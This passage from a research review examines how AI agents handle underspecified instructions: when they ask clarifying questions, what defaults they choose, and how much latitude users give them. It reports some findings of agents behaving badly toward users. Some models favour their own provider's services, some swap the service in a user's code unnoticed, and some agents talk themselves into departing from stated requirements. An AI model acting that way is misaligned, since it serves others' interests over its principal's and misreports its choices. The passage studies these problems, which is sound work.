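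The researchers then delete one or two details and run agents on the shortened instruction several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if results vary and some runs succeed, and benign if every run succeeds. The trials are necessary because judging a gap by the wording alone can be misleading. In one payroll task, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the remaining text still named the attendance data, the salary rates and a column headed "Total Earnings".

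For tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, 146 of 233 shortened instructions were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign. Those shares don't describe the gaps in ordinary instructions, because the method tends to remove details that look important. Pass-or-fail tests also count a badly formatted spreadsheet and a lost one as equal failures.

Replacing details with vague phrases lowered success rates more than deleting them. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the tasks when the researchers deleted details, but on 19.2% when they used phrases such as "a specific shade of blue" instead. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase makes the agent more likely to guess confidently, much as ambiguous goals seem to have done in AM-Bench.

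*LHAW* also gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model given the deleted details. The table shows results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how agents use software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The paper measures the gain in success per question, and the last column shows the inverse of that.

| Model | Complete instruction | Details removed | Details removed, with ask tool | Runs with a question | Questions per extra task solved |
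|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 7 |

The ask tool recovered 43% to 67% of the lost performance. Most of the gain came from outcome-critical gaps, where Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. GPT-5.2 gained about as much overall as Opus but asked twice as many questions per extra task.

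The models differed far more on programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had readily asked about tool use, asked in only 11% of runs, and its score stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These agents' instructions included a strong hint, "This task may be missing critical information," so the results show what agents do when told to look for gaps. Noticing a gap without being told to look is harder.

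### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested separately whether agents notice missing information and whether their questions help. They took 500 reports of problems in open-source Python projects and had GPT-4o summarise each one, leaving out the details needed to fix it. In the first test, agents were randomly given either the full report or the summary and could ask questions. An ideal agent would ask only when given a summary, while an agent that always or never asked would be right half the time.

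| Model | Accuracy, mild encouragement to ask | Accuracy, strong encouragement | Asked about a full report, strong | Did not ask about a summary, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

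When their instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reliably judged when to ask, and only with strong encouragement. With the same encouragement, Llama asked about nearly everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing. The summaries were deliberately uninformative, so subtler gaps would presumably be harder to notice.

These models are now old, but newer ones also had trouble when they had to find the gaps themselves. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five obstacles in each of 300 tasks. An agent might discover halfway through a database query that nobody had defined a "quick" pit stop. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it was given all the details, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The drops are so steep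 partly because an agent had to resolve every obstacle in a task to pass it.

Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure that penalises both silence and spam. Precision *P* is the share of an agent's questions that address a real obstacle, recall *R* is the share of obstacles that its questions resolve, and

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

An agent that resolves 80% of the obstacles but wastes 92% of its questions scores only 14.5% on Ask-F1. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex 22.3%. Ask-F1 weights every obstacle equally, which is reasonable here because each one blocks the task. In ordinary work, a question about the file format would count as much as one about the database.

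### How much performance comes back

In their second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems from the summaries as from the full reports. The proportion was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. These percentages overstate what the questions contributed, because agents could solve some problems from the summary alone. Asking questions improved performance by at most 74% over working from the summaries without asking.

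The number of questions a model asked was a poor predictor of how much they helped. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, yet both models obtained almost the same amount of new information. Sonnet searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the problem was unlikely to know.

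*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery more directly on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks, published in October 2026, come from software commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without a limit, and then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software meets every requirement.

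| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 51.5% |

Asking questions helped the agents a lot, but they stopped asking too soon. By the time an agent started work, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was used. The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted and had instructions to clarify critical details, so they seem to have misjudged how much information they still lacked. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed only 67% of the tasks.

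Some of the shortfall had other causes. The agent later misdescribed between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The two models in the table also failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so they could not have completed every task just by asking more questions.

Letting the agents keep asking questions while they wrote code made the results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code.

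Results on the tasks from Trinh and colleagues suggest the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of obstacles when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The two results may be compatible, because agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the supplied files before asking. A sensible order would be to explore, then ask, then make changes, and to stop and ask again if the work reveals a new gap. This order matters even more for destructive actions such as deletions, because an answer that arrives afterwards cannot prevent them.

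### Are the questions about the choices that matter?

Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter by pairing facts that change the best plan with "twins" that sound just as important but don't change it. In the task about rides, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which changed the plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which did not. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first, while one that works through a checklist will ask about both.

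The agents behaved more like the second kind. Before their first plan, the three models that asked regularly had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned only 37% of those facts.

When facts were missing, the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 28% when the agent had every fact from the start. The experiment made asking harder than it usually is, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. A real dispatcher would probably also have answered a general question such as "any other constraints?"

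Other evidence on whether agents ask more when the stakes are higher is mixed. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked only slightly more often when a mistake would spread further, and in AM-Bench they rarely asked about rules missing from the instruction. Agents did better in *LHAW*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more often about outcome-critical gaps than about benign ones, although it was not told which were which. The difference may be that agents notice a gap when it blocks their work, but can take a dangerous action without running into any difficulty.

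### Do questions defeat the purpose of delegating?

People delegate to save time and attention, and an agent that keeps asking questions uses up both. Trinh and colleagues remark that an agent that asked fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments showing that badly timed interruptions also harm people's work and that people need time to recover from them.

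The usual reply, that agents need to ask only about high-stakes gaps, works only if the agent can tell which choices are the important ones. Suppose an agent faces 40 open choices, of which 38 are like the file format and two are like the database, and each question subtracts 1 from the benefit. Asking about everything gains 42.8 and subtracts 40, for a net benefit of 2.8. Asking only about the two database-like choices gains 20 and subtracts 2, for a net benefit of 18. Asking about two choices picked at random would bring an average net benefit of only 0.14.

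*LHAW* tested whether agents ask more selectively when the user's time is scarce. In 300 runs on the MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that its user was waiting to answer questions, available but working on other things, or a busy executive. The gain is in the share of intermediate steps the agent completed.

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
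| Available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

With the busy executive, the agent asked 53% fewer questions than with the waiting user but lost only 35% of the gain, so the questions it dropped were less useful, on average, than those it kept. This is good evidence that an agent can ration its questions sensibly, but the description of the executive also included a rule to interrupt only if guessing would cause a factual failure. The agent may have been following that rule instead of judging for itself whether a question justified an interruption.

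Bundling questions could also reduce interruptions. The language model that judged the questions in *LHAW* counted bundling as a fault, because people may answer only part of a long question, but a busy principal might still prefer one message with four questions to four separate messages.

Real people are also less helpful than most simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the client's answers and requested changes to 561 of 4,418. An agent working with an ordinary, distracted principal would therefore probably have a lower recovery rate than agents had in these experiments.

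### Where the values come from

Every calculation of this kind requires someone to assign a value to each outcome. Dong and colleagues valued a correct diagnosis at ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. Tang and colleagues used tasks with a stated objective, such as the shortest total distance. For a real instruction, only the principal can supply these values, and a programmer who types "clean up the old branches" has not said how bad it would be to lose one.

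The principal often doesn't need to put an exact value on a mistake. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, if asking a question loses 1 unit of value, it is worth asking whenever the right result is worth at least 3.4 units more than the wrong one. The programmer only has to judge whether the difference is that large. A few broad rules, such as always asking before destroying something that has no backup, could cover many cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* similarly recommends training agents to require more certainty before an action that is irreversible or affects a whole system.

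Broad rules don't help when the principal doesn't know what is at stake. The programmer may not know that one of the old branches holds the only copy of a colleague's month of work, and if asked beforehand would say that a wrong deletion hardly matters. The agent might be the first to find out, by looking at the branch. It could then tell the programmer what it found and ask whether to delete the branch, which is a much better question than just asking whether to go ahead. Even then, the answer would reflect what the work is worth to the programmer, although the colleague would be the one to lose it.

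## What decides the choices that an instruction leaves open?

An agent that doesn't ask what its principal wants has to fall back on a default. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add payments to an app has not chosen a payment company. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code open requests of this kind. It picked Stripe in 64 of the 70 payment cases where they could identify its choice, although the requests didn't rule out the many other companies that process payments.

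### Where defaults come from

A default can have several sources, and different people control them.

| Source | Who shapes it | How it might settle "clean up the old branches" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer, and the people who wrote the text and code it learned from | Most examples in the training data delete branches, so the agent deletes them |
| Written rules for the model | The model's developer | The rules ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, so the agent shows a list first |
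| Standing instructions | The operator, meaning the business or team that sets the agent up | An instruction file tells the agent to archive |
| Harness | Whoever builds or configures the software around the model | The agent has no credentials for the remote, so it works on the programmer's own copy |
| Surroundings | Colleagues, websites, sellers | Earlier clean-ups in the project's history all archived branches, so the agent does the same |

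The sources overlap. For example, Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so a written rule can become a habit that the model follows even when the rule isn't in its context.

Standing instructions can settle far more than the request does. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code move 12 features of an old business system to a modern platform. They used the same short prompt for all 12, telling the agent to migrate whatever was in the current folder. Instruction files in the folder supplied the goal, the scope, the coding conventions and the layered design that the company already used for new projects. Someone who read only the prompt would have thought that the agent chose the design.

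An agent's surroundings can matter just as much. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* describes a rerun of Ong and Vikati's survey on newer models. In one run, the agent wrote its own login system instead of using Supabase, a hosted service, and explained that Supabase needs an account and access keys "only you can create". In another, it built a simple in-memory cache (a temporary store for frequently needed data) because the project had no database or caching service. These are the agent's own explanations and may not reflect what determined its choices, but both fit the projects it was working on. In established projects, earlier decisions determine even more of the choices. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the libraries (packages of ready-made code) agents used closely followed the norms of each programming language.

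To separate these sources, researchers have to change one at a time. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a protocol for doing this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents will build five kinds of program, and at each stage they must either write a component themselves or import a library. The researchers will compare runs with no instruction file, a file that favours libraries, and a file that favours custom code. They will also test whether a ban works better than a preference, and whether agents tell the user which libraries they added. The study has no results yet.

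### How developers tell their models to fill gaps

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how to interpret incomplete requests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to "respect the letter and spirit of instructions", which means considering the likely intent and context as well as the wording. Many of the Spec's style rules are only guidelines, which a user can override implicitly, for instance through the context of a conversation. Under the Spec, models should get approval before significant actions with side effects, but also avoid interrupting long tasks unnecessarily.

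Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It also says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Both companies' documents say the default should be whatever the principal would have chosen. But the model has to use what it learned in training to estimate what the principal would plausibly choose, and neither document lists which database or payment service to prefer. The constitution does say that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice, beyond the harm that Claude's own conduct could do to the company. Researchers can test whether models follow this rule about whom a default should serve.

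### How often a default meets an unstated requirement

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models do what a developer wanted but left out of the prompt. The tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each task had 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas, that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, in varying combinations, so the researchers could compare how often models met a requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. A script or a language model checked every output, and the model's verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

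The three models tested (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. Each case combines one requirement, one prompt and one model, and counts as reliable only if at least 98% of the outputs meet the requirement. A case in which 90% of outputs reminded travellers about visas would count as a failure, so the 41.1% is not an average success rate.

Models' defaults worked best for formatting, where they reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements. They met just 22.9% of requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. Even without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts, so developers seem to spend a good deal of effort writing down what a model would do anyway.

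Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements were about twice as fragile as stated ones. When they varied the other requirements in a prompt, the success rate for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than double the figure for a stated one. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

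Writing down every requirement did not reliably make models follow them all. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. A few requirements conflicted, but the models also missed many that had no obvious conflict. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

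Yang and colleagues then used software to search for the best subset of requirements to state. For Llama-3.3-70B, this raised performance by 3.8% on average and shortened prompts by 41% to 45%, largely by leaving out what the model already did by default. Omitting these requirements is deliberate and efficient, but it relies on default behaviour, which is the behaviour most likely to change with the next update.

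### What agents pick when nobody names a product

Yang and colleagues knew which requirements they were looking for, but other researchers have left a choice open and recorded what the model picked. Ong and Vikati gave Claude Code 2,430 requests in four small software projects. The requests covered 20 categories, such as databases and testing, and none named a tool. They used three Claude models and reset the project after every request. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses.

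The table compares those results with the rerun on Claude Fable 5, which produced 761 identifiable choices from 810 responses.

| Request | Most common choice, three older models | Most common choice, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated building and testing | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
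| Switches that turn features on or off | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |
| Login system | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Cache | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |

Some defaults were very strong. Redux, a well-known tool for managing an app's data, was never the main choice in the first survey, although the models mentioned it 23 times. The type of project mattered more than the wording of the request. Claude Code chose the hosting company Vercel for every JavaScript web project it was asked to deploy and Railway for 82% of the Python ones. Choices were fairly stable across five phrasings of the same question.

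Many of the requests asked for a recommendation, as in "i need a database, what should i use". These are closer to giving the agent explicit discretion, and a person who asks that way may check the answer more carefully than someone who types "add user authentication". Claude Code seldom returned the choice to the user. In 136 of the 2,430 responses (5.6%), it asked a clarifying question and the researchers could identify no pick.

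The rerun also shows how much the default choice can differ between models given the same request. Custom code made up 11% to 14% of choices for the three older models and about 21% for both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own cache. When users asked which service to use for feature switches, Fable 5 chose PostHog nine times out of nine, while Opus 4.8 chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once. The entropy of these choices is zero for Fable 5 and 1.35 bits for Opus 4.8.

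Agents from different companies also make different choices. In Amplifying's separate comparison of 1,452 choices, Codex most often picked Node.js to run JavaScript (50%), while Claude Code most often picked Bun (63%). Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make such tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter. In the first survey, it also used Claude Code to extract the choices from Claude Code's own responses.

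*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found similar concentration in eight older models that wrote code without acting as agents. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across 525 Python tasks that named none. The reference solutions for 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, a library for numerical work, but models imported it in 192 of those tasks.

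The same researchers asked the models to start five kinds of project for which Python is a poor fit, such as a fast trading platform. Each model made 100 attempts at each project. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. When the researchers asked the models which language would be best, the top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

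Choices can be concentrated in some parts of the work but not others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which analysed code from Kaggle data-science competitions, suggests that coding assistants are standardising style and implementation while overall approaches remain diverse. Its author expects approaches to become less diverse if people also delegate the problem-solving strategy.

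### Defaults that favour the model's own company

Kolt's concern, that an agent might fill gaps in favour of the company that built it, has since had a direct test. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, chose 20 programming jobs that need an outside service, such as file storage or translation, and for which several companies offer comparable products. Ten of the models they tested came from companies linked to one of those services. Three came from companies with no such link and served as controls. The measure of bias is

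bias = (share of the linked model's choices that go to its own company) − (share of the controls' choices that go to that company).

The subtraction matters because a Google model may choose Google's service just because the service is popular. If so, the controls should choose it about as often. The table shows the three largest effects, in percentage points.

| Model | Writing code directly | Working as an agent |
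|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI, counted with Microsoft) | +7.9 | +18.2 |

Six of the ten linked models had a statistically significant bias when writing code directly. All seven that also worked as agents favoured their own company in that role, and six of them had a significantly larger bias than when writing code directly. Showing a model the documented alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias. It cut Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

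An early choice also tended to carry over to later files. Each agent run produced ten files, and four of the later ones did jobs that did not depend on which company the first file used. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in those four files. Catal and colleagues suggest that this could lead to dependence on one company. The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, since a human programmer might stay with one company to avoid a second account and bill.

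Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent. A company's models may, for instance, have learned from more examples of its own products. But the effect on the user is the same whether or not anybody planned it.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied the concentration of such choices on a larger scale, with 17,014 prompts and seven models. When they asked for new code, they summarised the results with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality. With *n* providers ranked from least to most used, and *x*ᵢ the number of times the model used provider *i*,

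*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ ÷ (*n* × Σ *x*ᵢ).

The index is 0 if the model uses all providers equally, and the median across models and scenarios was 0.80. The meaning of a value depends on the number of providers, *n*. A model that always uses the same one of five providers has a *G* of 0.80, while a model that divides its choices evenly between two of 20 has a *G* of 0.90, even though its choice is less predictable. The shares themselves are easier to interpret. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its responses for speech recognition.

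Zhang and colleagues also gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2.0% of about 571,000 responses, the model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's. In these cases, the model overrode a choice already made in the code rather than filling a gap. In a small user study, 87% of participants did not notice such a change and accepted the code.

### Sellers and page layouts

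On a shopping site, people other than the model's developer can influence what an agent picks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told agents that a shopper had no particular requirements, then showed them eight products on a mock shopping page. For fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25%.

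The researchers shuffled the products at random and varied their prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of position alone. In their model, the chance of a purchase is proportional to e^*U*, where *U* is a score that adds up the effects of position, price and other features. For GPT-4.1, the top row added 1.045 to the score and the first column 1.122. If the products were identical, it would therefore buy the one at the top left about 8.7 (e^2.167) times as often as the one at the bottom right. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

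Whoever runs the site usually controls a product's position on the page, and sellers control the descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to these agents, that product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. The order in which proposals arrive can matter too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third.

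### Would the user have chosen the same thing?

When an agent fills a gap in an instruction the same way every time, its default is easy to mistake for obedience. A programmer who asks for payments and always gets Stripe has no obvious reason to think that anybody made a choice. Entropy over repeated runs would be close to zero, as it can be for any ambiguous instruction that an agent always reads the same way. But if the instruction allowed 20 companies, the programmer did not determine which one the agent used. Whoever shaped the default influenced that choice, such as the model's developer, the operator, or a seller whose product came first on a page.

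The opposing view is that a good default is what the user would have chosen anyway, so the user has lost no influence. A programmer who wants a working shop by Friday may be glad not to compare payment companies. Twist and colleagues note that widely used languages and libraries often make code easier to read, more reliable and more compatible with other software. Ong and Vikati concede that they can't tell from their survey whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

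This view is consistent with an agent always making the same choice. Suppose 60% of programmers would choose Redis for a cache, 40% would choose custom code, and nothing in the request shows which the user prefers. An agent that always picks Redis satisfies 60% of users. One that picks Redis 60% of the time and custom code 40% of the time satisfies 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. So an agent that does its best for each user will always pick Redis. The makers of a less popular product could lose every new customer this way.

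That argument doesn't explain all the results in these studies. Zhang and colleagues cite a report in which Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft had 23%. In the code that models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30% but Microsoft's was 2%. If the models had been picking the most popular provider, Amazon's share would have been close to 100%. Popularity also can't explain why linked models chose their own companies more often than the controls did. And an agent can't infer what a shopper wants from a product's place on a page.

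Researchers could get better evidence by having programmers compare the options and record a choice before they see what the agent picks, then counting how often the two match. In the example above, an agent that matches 75% of programmers does better than "always Redis", so it must be using some information about each user or project. An agent that matches 45% does worse than that rule, and its default may favour somebody other than the user, or it may be bad at predicting. Asking programmers afterwards would be less informative, because people who accept a result without noticing the choice have not endorsed it.

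Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the closest existing comparison in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They had 17 models choose between pairs of products in over 80,000 trials, and 30 people choose between the same pairs. Putting a product first changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, a better rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4, and a label such as "best seller" by 9.9. Some effects on agents were 90 points or more. A sensible default would explain some of that gap, because an agent that always buys the cheaper of two similar products will look far more sensitive to price than a varied group of people. Most of the models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes choices more uniform. Neither point justifies a large effect of product order. The agents weren't acting for the 30 people, so the experiment shows that agents choose differently from people in general,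 but not that they fail the particular person they work for.

Another test is to change a fact about the user that should affect the choice and see whether the agent's default changes too. When Allouah and colleagues told agents that the shopper was price-sensitive, the agents responded more strongly to price, but a product's position on the page still affected their choices. A default that changes with relevant facts about the user and ignores irrelevant ones probably serves the user. Researchers can find out who else influences the choice by keeping the instruction the same and swapping the model, the instruction file or the page layout.

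Disclosure would let users judge an agent's choices for themselves, but the agent may not report a choice it considers acceptable. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied a more serious version of this problem, in which agents convince themselves that they can depart from the task's stated requirements. One agent called its design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and went ahead. Asking agents to check their own plans for mistakes barely helped. Wang and Zhang instead told the agent that the people who wrote the task might revise it, and asked where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2% after it reconsidered those choices. A similar question might get agents to list the choices that an instruction left open, although nobody has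 yet shown that the list would be complete.

Defaults may also change what people want. A programmer who has used Stripe in every project because an agent installed it may sincerely tell a researcher that they prefer Stripe. Twist and colleagues describe a related loop, in which models favour popular tools, people publish the resulting code, and later models learn from it. After several years, a survey could find that agents' defaults match users' preferences almost perfectly because the defaults created those preferences. To rule that out, researchers would have to survey people who had not yet worked with the agent, or give different groups agents with different defaults and see whether their preferences diverge.

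## How much latitude do people give agents in practice?

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the instructions and chose what to leave open. Usage logs show what people hand over to agents in ordinary work and how closely they supervise them. Anthropic has published several studies of such logs, in which its Claude models read and rate customers' conversations.

### An average of 3.4 out of 5

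Anthropic publishes a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 on "AI autonomy", which they define as the degree to which users delegate decision-making to Claude. The average across 999,875 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, was 3.4.

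The autonomy rating is meant to measure something different from automation. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole job but leaves it few decisions to make. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API) gave it a task with minimal back-and-forth in 64% of cases, twice the share on Claude.ai, but on average they gave it less autonomy than Claude.ai users did.

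The average rating was 3.5 for both software development and personal life management, the two kinds of use that the report compares in detail. Claude estimated, however, that the software requests would take a person 3.3 hours without AI and the personal ones 1.8 hours.

An average also doesn't show how ratings are spread. The average is 3.4 if 60% of conversations score 3 and the rest score 4, but also if 40% score 1 and the rest score 5. In the first case nearly everyone delegates a moderate amount, while in the second most people delegate almost everything and the rest almost nothing. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* lists a standard deviation and a histogram among the published statistics, so researchers can check which pattern is closer.

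Appel and colleagues checked the ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which the company had permission to read because the users had submitted feedback. For API traffic, they used internal and synthetic examples. The autonomy scores improved substantially when the model reasoned in writing before giving a rating. The researchers are confident that their measures are directionally correct but warn against treating any of them as exact. A conversation rated 4 therefore probably involved more delegation than one rated 2, but a rating of 3.4 does not correspond to any particular share of decisions delegated.

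### What changed in later editions

The March 2026 edition repeated the analysis on conversations from February. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) transcribes the averages to two decimal places.

| Claude.ai conversations | Average autonomy |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.38 |
| February 2026 | 3.41 |
| February 2026, newer users | 3.42 |
| February 2026, users who joined at least six months earlier | 3.40 |

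The rise between November and February is equivalent to Claude rating about one conversation in 40 a point higher. It is statistically significant, but with around a million conversations in each sample, even a trivial difference would be. Appel and colleagues note that different Claude models can classify the same material differently, so a shift this small could also come from a change in the model doing the rating.

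Experience changed how people worked with Claude far more than it changed the rating. Newer users handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth in 38.1% of conversations, compared with 29.4% for longer-standing users. In its report on the March results, Anthropic (2026) says it had expected the opposite and had suggested a year earlier that sophisticated users might automate more.

The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses a scale from "none" to "extreme" and breaks the rating down by what Claude produced. Calculations, translations and answers to questions scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. Anthropic's explanation is that easily specified tasks involve little autonomy. The source text largely determines a translation, but even a careful request for a website will leave open many choices about layout, colours and tools, so a high rating is weak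 evidence of careless wording.

Scores also varied by product. Claude Code scored higher than the chat service and Cowork, another Anthropic product, for 26 of 31 types of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, more than ten times the change between November and February. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when they asked for the same type of output. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

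Claude Code users choose the most powerful models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range Sonnet models. The remaining gap suggests that the harness affects how much people delegate, but people who already want to delegate may also be more likely to open Claude Code. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

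Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that, in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions rose faster. According to a summary of the study posted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks.

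Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping into groups.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 13% understates how often the agent stopped because of a gap in its instructions. An agent that stops to offer a choice between approaches has also found something the instructions did not settle, and including these cases raises the share to 48% of stops. Even 48% does not estimate how many instructions were underspecified, because it excludes gaps that agents filled without stopping, as they often did in controlled tests.

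People's reasons for interrupting agents partly show which gaps the agents missed. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or correct the agent. Some of these interruptions presumably supplied details the agent should have asked for, but others may have corrected plain mistakes.

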